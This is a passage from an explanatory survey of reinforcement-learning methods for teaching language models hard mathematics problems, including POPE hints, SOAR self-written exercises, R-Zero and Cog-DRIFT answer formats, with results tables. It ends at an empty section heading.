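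The training set contained equal numbers of guided and unaided versions. The guided versions provide rewards from the start, and the unaided ones provide them once the model begins to solve them. Each problem received eight rollouts per training step, each limited to about 16,000 tokens. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) reports that the procedure for choosing hints is not publicly available, so its comparison with POPE uses fixed fractions of the solution as hints.

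### Exploration bonuses that failed

Before turning to hints, Qu and colleagues tried three changes to the training objective that should encourage a model to explore. None made more of the hard problems solvable than plain reinforcement learning did.

One was an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so rewarding higher entropy encourages more varied answers. Early in training, entropy rose out of control and the model never recovered. The share of problems with no correct answer in eight attempts stayed close to what it was under plain training.

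Another change loosened clipping, the limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, so that training could reinforce rare correct solutions more strongly. This also increased entropy, but the model didn't solve more problems. Qu and colleagues suggest that one update is too small to teach the model the whole solution but large enough to disturb its usual choices. Much of the extra probability goes to words such as "wait" and "maybe", after which many different continuations are possible. Repeating such updates makes the answers increasingly random.

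The third change trained the model to maximise pass@k instead of pass@1. With n rollouts, of which c are correct, this method gives each rollout the following reward:

correct: k/n

wrong: (k/n) · [1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1)/C(n − 1, k − 1)]

The bracket is the chance that k − 1 of the other rollouts, chosen at random, include a correct one. A wrong answer therefore earns some reward when it appears alongside a correct one, which reduces the pressure on the model to repeat the same successful answer. With eight rollouts, one of them correct, and k = 4, the correct rollout earns 0.5 and each wrong one about 0.21. If every rollout is wrong, the bracket and all the rewards are 0, so the model learns nothing from that group. In the experiment, larger values of k lowered both average reward and the number of hard problems solved.

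### Interference from easy problems

Easier graphs had helped a model learn the star-graph puzzle, so Qu and colleagues also tried adding easier mathematics problems. They mixed the 256 hard problems with 256 that the base model solved about 30% of the time. Pass@32 on the hard problems rose faster at first than it did when training on the hard problems alone, but it levelled off lower. Adding problems that the base model solved about 60% of the time left even more of the hard problems unsolved.

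They then reduced the experiment to two problems, one hard and one easy. The easy problem was closely related to the hard one in one run and unrelated in another. They measured relatedness by converting the text of each problem into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. A third run paired the hard problem with its own guided version. All three companion problems had similar starting success rates, so differences in difficulty should not explain the results.

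When the model trained on the hard problem alone, it usually earned no reward until one lucky success, after which it learned quickly. When the easy, unrelated problem was added, the model mastered it, but progress on the hard one nearly stopped. The model learned the hard problem faster with the guided version than when it trained on that problem alone. The effect of the related problem is less clear, because the main text of *POPE* reports that learning sped up slightly, while a figure caption reports that the hard problem took many more steps than it did alone. In both accounts, the related problem did much less harm than the unrelated one.

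Qu and colleagues call this ray interference, a term from earlier reinforcement learning research for the tendency to keep improving on tasks that already earn rewards. With eight rollouts per group, a problem with a 30% success rate changes the model about 118 times as often as one with a 0.1% success rate. If the two problems require similar reasoning, many of those changes help with both. Otherwise, the changes may make the rare correct solution to the hard problem even less likely.

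Interference may not explain the whole loss in the larger mixtures. Adding 256 easy problems to 256 hard ones also halves the training on the hard problems unless the run is longer, which could explain some of the slower progress. The two-problem experiment is better evidence of interference because it also compares success on the hard problem after equal numbers of rollouts on that problem.

### Results on training and held-out problems

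The table gives the main results without hints, in percent. The columns for the hard problems show performance on training data. AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 were held out.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 (training data) | Hard set, pass@16 (training data) | AIME 2025, pass@1 (held out) | HMMT 2025, pass@1 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Hard only | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
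| Hard and guided | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| Hard, guided and 256 easy | 14.3 | 38.9 | 58.8 | 38.1 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| Hard, guided and 1,000 easy | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |

On the hard training problems, guidance raised pass@16 from 32.9% to 42.5% (from about 84 to 109 of the 256 problems). It helped more when easy problems were mixed into the training set. With 1,000 easy problems and no guidance, the model solved a hard problem on 2.2% of attempts. Adding the guided versions raised this to 14.0%, even though it slightly reduced the unaided hard problems' share of the training set. Guidance therefore seems to prevent much of the damage that easy problems cause.

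The easy problems hurt performance on the hard set, but adding 1,000 of them raised the held-out AIME score from 49.6% to 61.9%. Adding guidance then left that score almost unchanged, at 62.0%. Qu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the easy problems being similar in difficulty to the AIME questions. An experimenter who looked at only one of the two results would miss either the benefit of the easy problems or the harm.

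Guidance made more difference on HMMT. In the mixture with 1,000 easy problems, it raised pass@1 from 37.0% to 40.5%, about one more question out of 30, and pass@16 from 60.1% to 70.4%, about three more. But even on HMMT, adding 256 easy problems to the hard set (37.2%) helped almost as much as adding guidance (37.8%).

These benchmarks do not show whether guided training helps with new problems as hard as those in the training set. The base model succeeded on 48% of its AIME attempts and 29% of its HMMT attempts, so the gains may come from questions it could already answer sometimes. In another experiment, a teacher model's derivations helped only with the problems they were written for.

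The same solutions were much less useful as text to imitate. After Qu and colleagues trained the model to reproduce them in full, its pass@16 on the hard set was 12.4%, and its AIME score fell to 33.9%. Training it on the POPE hints followed by correct continuations that the base model had written gave a pass@16 of 24.5%, still below plain reinforcement learning on the hard problems. Starting reinforcement learning from that model did not help, because its answers had lost much of their variety. Access to extra information therefore does not by itself explain the benefit of POPE. The small Llama models in the AdaBack experiments, by contrast, did benefit from imitating solutions first, perhaps because they had less reasoning ability to lose.

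### Why hints can carry over

POPE never trains the model to write the hint, so it is not obvious why the model gets better at solving problems without it. Qu and colleagues explain this as stitching. The hint takes the model to a point from which it can sometimes reach the answer, and training makes it better at finishing from there. If a later unaided attempt reaches a similar point, the model can already continue to the answer. The attempt then earns a reward, which also reinforces the steps that led to that point.

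This resembles the two-halves argument for QuestA, but POPE does not shorten the hint over time to close the gap between the start of the problem and the end of the hint. According to Qu and colleagues, the model's habit of checking and revising its work helps close that gap. A guided answer often restates the problem, repeats steps from the hint or goes back to try another approach, so the model practises from many points near the start, including some it could reach without help.

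To test this explanation, they changed the instruction that accompanied the hint. Under the new instruction, the model had to begin with the next step and was not allowed to repeat, paraphrase or mention any part of the partial solution. It solved more guided problems than under the ordinary instruction, but its pass@32 on the unaided versions was lower. A model can therefore get better at using hints while learning less about solving the original problem.

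In one example, the problem was to find the smallest upper bound on a sum of fractions, and the hint began by constructing extreme cases. Without the hint, the model trained with ordinary POPE also considered extreme patterns, though not the specific sequence in the hint, while the model trained with the changed instruction mostly tried equal values and standard inequalities.

The experiment supports the explanation but does not fully rule out others. The changed instruction also taught the model to start in the middle of an argument, which does not suit a problem with no hint. This could weaken transfer even if revisiting earlier steps were not especially important. The model had also trained on hinted versions of the same problems it was tested on, so the test measures transfer from a hinted problem to its original version, not to new problems.

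### Where guided training falls short

POPE needs a known solution to every hard problem. Most training collections include solutions, but an unsolved research problem has none. The model must also understand the solution well enough to build on it. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that hints may not be enough when the model lacks knowledge the problem requires.

The label "never solved" also makes the problems sound harder for the base model than they were. Qu and colleagues chose problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row, but when they tested it again, it succeeded on 0.6% of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 0.57% on a problem has a 48% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Plain reinforcement learning then raised pass@16 from 7.4% to 32.9%, so the model could learn to solve many of these problems with more practice and no hints. Guidance added a smaller gain of 9.6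 points on top of that.

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Off-Context GRPO*. Guided training makes a model more likely to solve a problem when the prompt contains a hint, but this does not guarantee that it will do better on the problem alone, which is how users will present it. In their experiments, guided methods did worse than plain GRPO on models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, which suggests that small models may have more trouble carrying over what they learn to prompts without hints.

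Their remedy multiplies the influence of each guided rollout y by

w(y) = π(y | problem) / π(y | problem with hint)

This weight is small if the model would rarely have written the answer without the hint. If p is the success rate without the hint and q is the rate with it, the average weight is p/q for correct rollouts and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for wrong ones. For example, if p is 0.1% and q is 50%, correct rollouts have an average weight of 1/500 and wrong ones have an average weight of about 2.

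Uncorrected hints give a strong signal for a slightly different task. A full correction restores the right training target but also brings back the weak signal. In the idealised version of the method, correct and wrong rollouts contribute (1 − q)∇p and q∇p on average, which add up to ∇p, the same gradient that is tiny when success is rare. The hint can still make that gradient easier to estimate, and the practical method differs from the ideal one because it corrects each token separately and limits the size of the correction. Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.9 percentage points over plain GRPO on mathematics benchmarks.

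Sometimes the model needs to learn the part that the hint supplies. *PIVOT* (2026) tested this on Survo puzzles, in which the player fills a grid with numbers to match given row and column sums. The POPE-style hints came from a teacher model's attempts. Even when the researchers kept only attempts that reached a correct answer, pass@8 was 0.9%. Training the model to write the teacher's opening steps itself raised pass@8 to 94.2%. If the model never produces a suitable opening, practice at finishing has little effect on its unaided attempts.

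### A simulation of temporary hints

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, RGPO, that uses hints to find correct answers for training. The model first tries each problem unaided. If every attempt fails, RGPO reveals one more piece of the solution the next time the problem comes up. If any attempt succeeds, it removes a piece. RGPO keeps an answer produced with a hint only if it earns a higher reward than every unaided attempt at the same problem. It then trains the model to produce that answer from the original problem, without the hint.

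In October 2026, they tested the method in a simulation without a language model. Each problem was a series of decisions, each with 16 options. The simulated learner was already good at 32 kinds of decision but chose at random on eight hard kinds. A hard problem contained four hard decisions, so the chance of getting all four right was at most one in 65,536. The learner could also skip the reasoning and guess among 100 final answers.

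Phan and colleagues deliberately put mistakes in the reference solutions. For three of the eight hard kinds of decision, the solution always recommended the same wrong option. The full solution also revealed the final answer. The table shows percentage accuracy on hard problems without hints, after three passes through the training data.

| Method | Hard training problems | Held-out hard problems |
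|---|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO with added training on hinted prompts | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| GRPO with imitation of the reference solutions | 18.7 | 12.8 |
| RGPO without checking guided answers | 18.7 | 12.8 |
| RGPO with the full solution always shown | 71.2 | 1.0 |
| RGPO | 99.5 | 99.5 |

Imitating the references failed mainly because the model also learned their mistakes. If the four hard decisions in a problem are independent draws, only about 15% of problems include none of the three faulty kinds of decision, which is close to the accuracy the imitation methods reached. Guided answers that contained mistakes earned no reward, so RGPO discarded them.

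Always showing the full solution produced the clearest case of memorisation. The learner scored 71.2% on hard training problems but only 1% on new ones, which is what it would get by guessing among the 100 possible answers. It had learned the answers to particular problems but no method it could use on others.

RGPO accepted an average of only 7.4 guided answers per run. This was enough because the same eight hard decisions appeared in many problems. Once the learner had three of a problem's four hard decisions right, it could guess the fourth about once in 16 attempts, often enough for ordinary reinforcement learning to take over. The simulation shows that solving a few problems can make many others learnable if they share the same difficult steps, but it does not show how often competition problems share them.

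Training on hinted prompts, the closest equivalent to POPE in the table, scored low, but the run had only 48 updates, and the probability of correct solutions was rising even though accuracy remained low. The score therefore does not prove that such training cannot work.

Phan and colleagues also trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B. Its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 19.7% with GRPO, 19.5% with QuestA and 26.8% with RGPO. Hints may not explain all of this gain, because RGPO's guided prompts also contain the model's previous answer and that answer's score.

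Checking the result is also less reliable in real mathematics than in the simulation, where one wrong decision makes the whole chain of reasoning fail. In one of their examples, the model had to find the smallest perfect square above 1 whose number of factors is also a perfect square. It first gave the right answer, 36, but in the wrong format, so it received no reward. Its guided answer corrected the format and passed the check, although it still reached 36 through an irrelevant argument about perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors.

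## Stepping stones a model writes for itself

Guided versions require a worked solution to every hard problem, and smaller puzzles require a program to generate them. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both requirements by having the model write its own easier problems. Their system, SOAR, needs only a collection of hard problems with known final answers. They reason that a model that can't solve a difficult calculus problem may still be able to write simple chain rule exercises, because its original training included many of them.

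SOAR uses two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a writer that makes up problems with answers and a student that trains on them. The writer's reward is the student's improvement on real hard problems, which the writer never sees. The writer's prompt names some areas of mathematics and the required format but contains no sample problems, because in early trials the writer often copied them. The writer can therefore learn which problems help only from its rewards.

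### The two loops

An outer loop trains the writer, and an inner loop trains the student. Each outer step works like this:

1. The writer produces four sets of 64 problems. The software rejects badly formatted ones and asks for replacements, but it does not check whether a problem makes sense or whether its answer is right.
2. The software draws 64 real hard problems from the training data and measures the current student's accuracy on them. This student is the baseline.
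3. For each set, four copies of the baseline student train separately for 10 updates. Each update uses eight problems, with 32 rollouts per problem.
4. Each trained copy answers the 64 real problems. The set's reward is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the baseline's accuracy.
5. The software updates the writer to make the problems in the better sets more likely. All 64 problems in a set receive the same reward.
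6. The next outer step starts again from the baseline student, unless the average reward over the last three steps is above 0.01. In that case, the software promotes a trained student to be the new baseline. It takes the set with the highest reward and picks the copy with the median result.

A run lasts at most 200 outer steps. After a promotion, the student trains for five more updates in each inner loop. The promotion questions are the sets that led to promotions, and they totaled 128 to 256 problems per run.

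If R₁ to R₄ are the rewards of the four sets, the advantage of set k is its reward minus the average of the other three:

Aₖ = Rₖ − (1/3) · Σ Rₘ, summed over the sets m other than k

This is 4/3 times the advantage GRPO would give without dividing by the standard deviation, so the sets rank in the same order.

The rewards are very small. A promotion threshold of 0.01 is 0.64 of a problem out of 64, so the writer learns from differences of about one extra correct answer. Chance could easily produce a difference this small, so four students are trained on each set. In the test that sets the reward, the students also always choose the most likely next token, which removes sampling randomness.

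### One round with made-up numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the baseline student solves one of the 64 real problems, and the trained students get these results:

| Set | Correct answers by its four students | Average gain in problems | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 3, 2 | +1.00 | +0.016 | +0.004 |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | −0.25 | −0.004 | −0.022 |
| C | 1, 2, 1, 2 | +0.50 | +0.008 | −0.007 |
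| D | 2, 3, 3, 4 | +2.00 | +0.031 | +0.025 |

The update makes the problems in set D more likely and those in set B less likely. Set C receives a negative advantage even though its students improved, because the other sets did better on average. A good problem in set B becomes less likely along with the rest of the set, and only many rounds of training can average out such mistakes.

The average reward in this round is 0.013. If the two previous rounds averaged 0.009 and 0.011, the three-step average is 0.011, which triggers a promotion. One of the students from set D with three correct answers becomes the new baseline, and the 64 problems in set D join the promotion questions. From then on, a set that only brings students up to three correct answers earns no reward, so the writer has to find problems that help a better student.

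In a real run on HARP, a collection of competition problems, rewards rose between steps 18 and 27 and led to a promotion. They then dropped, and rose again between steps 80 and 86, which led to a second promotion. The writer began with word problems and basic formulas and later moved to short, equation-heavy problems in algebra and calculus.

### Results on held-out hard problems

A problem counted as hard if the base model failed it in all 128 rollouts, each limited to 1,024 tokens. Sundaram and colleagues split the hard problems at random into a training half and a held-out half. The held-out halves contained 360 problems from MATH, 714 from HARP and 158 from OlympiadBench. The MATH problems all came from its official test questions. The base model had solved 60% of the official training questions but only 37% of the test questions, which suggested that it had already seen some of the training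 questions.

To test the promotion questions, they trained a fresh student on those questions and the hard training half. They also tested the promoted student directly. The table gives percentages on the held-out halves, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@32 | HARP, pass@1 | HARP, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 0.2 ± 0.0 | 6.4 ± 0.0 |
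| Hard only | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 8.2 ± 1.0 |
| Hard only, 128 rollouts per problem | 1.4 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 7.4 | – | – |
| Hard and promotion questions | 1.7 ± 1.0 | 18.9 ± 5.3 | 0.7 ± 0.3 | 12.3 ± 2.0 |
| Promoted student | 1.0 ± 0.2 | 18.1 ± 2.4 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 11.8 ± 1.2 |
| Hard and 128 new questions from the SOAR writer | 1.6 ± 0.5 | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| Hard and 128 questions from a writer rewarded for difficulty | 1.0 ± 0.6 | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 9.6 ± 2.1 |
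| Hard and 128 real HARP problems | 2.4 ± 1.0 | 23.0 ± 3.9 | 0.4 ± 0.0 | 8.7 ± 1.1 |
| Hard and 128 real MATH problems | 2.1 ± 0.0 | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 0.6 ± 0.1 | 11.9 ± 0.9 |
| Hard and 6,750 real MATH problems | 2.7 ± 0.2 | 22.0 ± 2.4 | 1.7 ± 0.2 | 16.2 ± 0.4 |

Compared with training on hard problems alone, the paper reports about four times the pass@1 and twice the pass@32 on MATH, and about twice the pass@1 and one and a half times the pass@32 on HARP. The rounded pass@1 figures in the table give ratios of 3.4 on MATH and 1.75 on HARP. The student solved about 68 of the 360 held-out MATH problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 35, but more than 98% of its individual attempts were still wrong.

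Sundaram and colleagues acknowledge that the base model solves some of these problems when tested again, so the improvement has to be measured from 7.5%, not zero. The same happened with POPE. Luck in selecting the problems affects every row of the table equally, so it cannot explain why SOAR did better than training on the hard problems alone.

The promotion questions came only from runs with several promotions, two for each collection, so their results could look better than a typical run's. The row for new questions from the SOAR writer helps check this because it covers all four writers trained on each collection. Its MATH result is about the same, and its HARP result is about one point lower.

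The writer was trained without OlympiadBench. Students trained only on the benchmark's hard problems reached a pass@32 of 6.9% ± 2.7. Adding promotion questions from the HARP runs raised this to 12.0% ± 3.0, and adding those from the MATH runs raised it to 10.6% ± 2.7. These gains amount to about eight and six more problems out of 158, respectively. Pass@1 rose from 0.3% to 0.5% in both cases.

The best training order also varied by dataset. On MATH, students trained on the easier problems for 64 steps and then on the hard ones alone. On HARP and OlympiadBench, that order made performance peak early and then suddenly collapse, so students trained on a mixture of easier and hard problems throughout. Sundaram and colleagues made these choices using other sources of easy problems to avoid favouring SOAR.

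### How much the trained writer adds

SOAR could help simply because any solvable problems give the student something to learn from. Two controls test this possibility, one using questions from a writer that had no reinforcement learning and the other using problems written by people.

On MATH, training with questions from the untrained writer also worked better than training on hard problems alone, though results varied a lot between runs. Students trained with the SOAR writer's questions did about as well as the best of those runs, and more consistently. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the base model can already write useful problems and that the outer loop makes it do so more reliably. On OlympiadBench, the results of the trained and untrained writers overlapped much more, so much of the improvement there may come from easier practice in general and not from anything the writer learned.

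On MATH, 128 randomly chosen real problems did slightly better than the promotion questions, so an experimenter who already has a collection of ordinary competition problems would gain little from SOAR there. On HARP, the promotion questions did better than 128 real HARP problems and about as well as 128 from MATH. The full set of 6,750 real problems did better still. Measured by pass@32, the promotion questions achieved about 75% of the full set's gain on MATH and about 50% on HARP.

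The trained writer was no better than the base model at solving the hard problems, so learning to write useful exercises is at least partly separate from learning to solve those problems.

The method was also sensitive to how the writer generated questions and answers. When it wrote the question first and answered it in a separate turn, rewards soon levelled off, no run got beyond one promotion, and pass@32 on MATH was between 8.0% and 11.4%, close to the result of training on hard problems alone.

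### Problems with wrong answers

Sundaram and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge whether samples of the generated problems were well posed, meaning complete and solvable, and whether the attached answers were correct. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many meaningfully different items a set contains.

| Source of the problems | Well posed | Correct answer | Vendi score (128 problems) |
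|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained writer | 53.6% | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| Writer rewarded for difficulty | 63.5% | 55.5% | 10.8 |
| SOAR writer | 70.0% | 36.5% | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) |
| Promotion questions | 64.6% | 32.8% | 28.3 |

Only about a third of the promotion questions had correct answers, compared with more than half of the questions from the writer rewarded for difficulty, yet the promotion questions helped more. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a question's structure and coherence matter more than whether its answer is correct.

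One reason may be that many wrong answers have no effect. The student gets the main reward only when its answer matches the stored one. If the stored answer is wrong and no rollout matches it, all the properly formatted rollouts receive the same reward and the student learns nothing from the question. Most of the learning would then come from the third of the questions whose stored answers are correct. In a collection of 128 to 256 promotion questions, that is roughly 42 to 84, which may be enough. Students trained on 64 questions from the SOAR writer did about as well on average as those trained on 128, though their results varied more.

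Other wrong answers may still be useful for training. About a quarter of the promotion questions had answers with sound logic but a mistake in the final calculation. The writer and the student began as the same model, so the student may sometimes make the same mistake and earn the reward. This reinforces the mistake, but also the correct steps before it.

It is also possible that the student mainly learns to present its answers properly. Its reward was not strictly binary. A correct answer earned 120 points, but a wrong one still earned 10 if it appeared in the required box, or 20 if the checker rejected it even though it contained the right answer. So a problem with a wrong stored answer can still teach the student to finish and box its answer. But the students that trained only on hard problems received the same points for formatting, so those points alone should not put the SOAR students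 ahead. The format of the questions is also unlikely to be the explanation, because questions from every writer had to pass the same filter.

General practice is harder to rule out as an explanation. The two relevant controls, the untrained writer and the real problems, both suggest that general practice accounts for a good part of the gain on MATH. The wrong answers do not weaken this explanation, since a set with enough sound problems still provides practice.

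The comparison between writers cannot isolate the effect of correct answers, because the writer rewarded for difficulty produced more correct answers but also far fewer kinds of problem. No run kept the same questions and changed only their answers. Correcting the wrong answers, or replacing the correct ones with wrong ones, would show directly how much correctness matters.

### Rewarding difficulty or agreement instead

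Most systems that train a model on problems it writes base the reward on how the student does on the new problem. This takes less compute than rewarding measured progress, which requires training a set of students to find out what they learn from the problem. The table compares three approaches.

| System | When the writer earns the most | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| SOAR | The student improves on real hard problems | The writer, unchecked |
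| Absolute Zero | The model solves the new problem rarely, but at least once | A program that runs the code |
| R-Zero | Half of the student's answers agree | The student's most common answer |

*Absolute Zero* (2025) has a single model both write and solve programming tasks. The model writes a program and an input, for example, and then has to predict the output. Running the program gives the correct answer, so the stored answers are reliable. If the model solves a task with success rate s, the writing reward is

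1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

A task that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. This rewards the model for writing difficult tasks, even if they don't help with anything else.

Mathematics problems in ordinary language have no such automatic source of answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses majority agreement instead. The student answers each new question 10 times, and its most common answer becomes the stored one. The writer's reward is 1 − |2p̂ − 1|, as in the system of Liu and colleagues, but p̂ is now the share of answers that match the stored one. The writer also receives a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The software keeps a question for training only if three to seven of the 10 answers match the stored one.

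The weakness is that the reward is highest where the majority answer is least certain. If the student guesses on a yes-or-no question, an average of 62% of its answers will agree, and the reward is about 0.75 out of 1 before any penalty. An ambiguous question can score well for the same reason. VentureBeat reported that as the questions became harder, the share of majority answers that matched a stronger model's answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

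R-Zero still improved its models at first. After three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks had risen from 42.6% to 49.1%. Questions from an untrained writer raised it to 45.0%, so training the writer contributed more than half of the gain. With further rounds, performance fell at every model size Huang and colleagues tested. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, while the four-billion-parameter model kept improving for three.

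SOAR avoids these issues because a useless or ambiguous question gets no reward unless students improve on real problems with known answers. But SOAR therefore needs such problems, whereas Absolute Zero and R-Zero start without any.

### Why variety collapses

Sundaram and colleagues compared SOAR's reward with a difficulty reward inside the same system. The writer in this control received 1 − s for each problem that the student solved at least once in 32 attempts, averaged over the set. Its reward rose smoothly during training, but its problems became less varied, and its final Vendi score was 69% below the untrained writer's. They trained three writers this way. Students that used one writer's problems made little or no progress on any of the three collections. The other two writers did better, and some of their problem sets were very effective.

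The averaging may explain this. Under the difficulty reward, 64 near-copies of one suitable problem receive as much reward as 64 different problems of the same difficulty, so a writer that has found one high-reward type gains nothing by looking for another. SOAR rewards the whole set for its effect on the student. Near-copies usually teach a student less than a varied set, so repetition tends to lower the reward even without an explicit penalty.

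This comparison may make difficulty rewards look worse than they are in practice. The control had no penalty for repetition, while R-Zero has one and Absolute Zero shows the task-writing model earlier tasks and asks for something different. Removing R-Zero's penalty lowered its average mathematics score from 49.1% to 45.8%.

Even with a penalty for repetition, questions can become less varied. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's questions became more repetitive while its repetition penalty fell. The penalty compares only the wording of questions in the current batch, so the writer can reuse questions from earlier rounds without being penalized. It can also change the story and keep the mathematics, such as by replacing chickens and rabbits with cars and wheels. *R-Diverse* keeps a record of all earlier questions and compares the programs that solve them rather than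 their wording. With these changes, the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base reached 50.7% after three rounds and 52.6% after five, while R-Zero usually stopped improving or declined after three.

A difficulty reward can also disappear when the student's answers lose their variety. The student then solves each problem either every time or never, and the writer gets no reward in either case. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) observed this with one training algorithm and found that another kept the student's answers varied enough for the writer to keep learning.

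Difficulty rewards seem to work better when something else guarantees varied problems and correct answers. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula as the control in SOAR, but to choose settings for a puzzle generator instead of training a writer. Its software also tries random settings and small changes to settings that already work. On the DICE task, the model scored 71.8 after long training, compared with 33.3 for the baselines. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the writer receives varied sample problems to discourage repetition. Rewarding the structure of its problems worked better than rewarding it based on success rates.

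### The cost of measuring progress

SOAR's reward takes a lot of compute because every outer step trains 16 students, which together produce about 41,000 rollouts. A full run took 48 to 60 hours on 32 high-end GPUs, roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. Training one fresh student on the resulting questions took about 96 GPU-hours. Creating the questions therefore took 16 to 20 times as much compute as training one student on them, although other students can reuse them.

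As a control with more compute, Sundaram and colleagues increased the number of rollouts per hard problem from 32 to 128. This raised pass@32 on MATH from 9.6% to 12.4%, still well below SOAR's 18.9%. But the control used only about four times the sampling of an ordinary run, far less than SOAR's total compute. Its results also had a standard deviation of 7.4 points, so some runs probably came close to SOAR. Training for longer would not have been a better control, because performance on the held-out problems fell late in training.

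All the SOAR experiments used one model with three billion parameters. A larger model might write better problems, but each of the many student runs would take more compute. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment, and later work has mostly applied the idea of rewarding progress to other tasks.

Two projects from October 2026, *Sherpa* and *The Assistance Dilemma*, reward a tutor model for how much a simulated student improves after a conversation. *The Assistance Dilemma* found that such a reward is not enough on its own, because the way researchers measure learning determines whether the tutor does better by teaching or by giving the answer away. A SOAR writer cannot give away the answers to the hard problems, because it never sees those problems.

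## Easier versions made from the hard problem

SOAR's exercises may not teach the skills that the hard problems require. Other methods start from one hard problem and make it easier. The smallest change keeps the question and narrows the range of possible answers. Larger changes add hints or replace the question with new ones, and somebody has to check the answer to each new question.

### The same question with a narrower answer

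Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cog-DRIFT*, left each question as it was and changed only how much the model could see of the answer. One of their problems asks how many cells of a 9 × 9 board can be cut along both diagonals before the board falls to pieces. The answer is 21. Each problem appears in up to four formats, from easiest to hardest:

- Four options, such as 18, 21, 24 and 15.
- Ten options.
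- A partly hidden answer, such as "2_".
- The original open question.

In every format, the model must write out the answer rather than the letter of an option. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one of the two models in the study, wrote the wrong options and chose which digits to hide. This doesn't require a stronger model because the problem collection already includes the correct answers. Scripts checked that the correct answer appeared exactly once among the options and that the visible digits matched it.

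Each problem starts with four options, and the model gets eight attempts at a time. If at least half the attempts are correct, the problem moves up to the next format; otherwise it stays in its current one.

A random choice among four options is right 25% of the time, so scores on the easiest format include lucky guesses. Before training, Qwen scored 33.8% on the four-option versions. If it guessed whenever it could not solve a problem, it solved about 12% of them, and roughly two thirds of its correct answers were luck. GRPO gives a lucky answer the same reward as a solved one. Even if the model only guesses, 90% of groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones, so training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a lucky choice. Over many problems this should mostly add noise. But options also allow shortcuts that work, such as trying each one in the question, and the model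 can't use these once the options are gone.

At first, some problems can move up through lucky guesses. Eight random guesses among four options include at least four correct ones 11% of the time, so after six rounds about half of the problems would have moved up by luck alone. With ten options, the chance per round falls to 0.5%. The final tests on hard problems use the open format, which has no options to choose from.

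Chen and colleagues tested the method on 192 held-out problems that Qwen had failed in all 64 rollouts. As a control, they ran plain GRPO on the same 958 training problems in their original format. The table gives percentage accuracy for Qwen and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, plain GRPO | Qwen, four formats | Llama before | Llama, plain GRPO | Llama, four formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
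| Held-out hard problems | 0.0 | 6.4 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| OmniMATH-Hard (olympiad problems) | 15.7 | 16.4 | 18.6 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.9 | 31.9 | 51.7 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 41.7 | 27.3 | 40.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 23.6 | 31.8 | 36.0 | 15.3 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Date Understanding | 87.7 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 54.9 | 38.9 | 62.8 |

Qwen starts at 0% on the hard problems only because of how Chen and colleagues selected them, so the gain over plain GRPO is more informative. That gain is about seven problems out of 192 for Qwen and 17 for Llama. The problems are new and in their original format, so the gain doesn't come from memorisation or guessing.

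The large improvement on GPQA is harder to interpret. Its questions come with four options, and the model again had to write out the answer. Qwen initially scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it had trouble with the format. It then got a lot of practice at this kind of question during training.

Combining formats seems to help. In a simpler experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen to reproduce its own correct solutions to the easier versions. It scored 14.8% on OmniMATH-Hard after training on four-option questions and 16.2% after training on partly hidden answers, close to the untrained model's 15.7%. Training on both gave 18.4%. With reinforcement learning, the model improved for a while and then levelled off when trained on an equal mixture of all four formats, but it kept improving when trained with the schedule.

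Qwen failed 8,922 problems in all 64 rollouts, but many were impossible to get right because they referred to a missing figure or had a wrong stored answer. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, judged only 5,922 to be complete and answerable. When it answered each problem three times, its most common answer matched the stored one on 958, and these became the training set. GPT-5.4 therefore helped select the problems, but the control used the same problems, so the selection cannot explain the difference between the two methods.

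### Hints written by a stronger model

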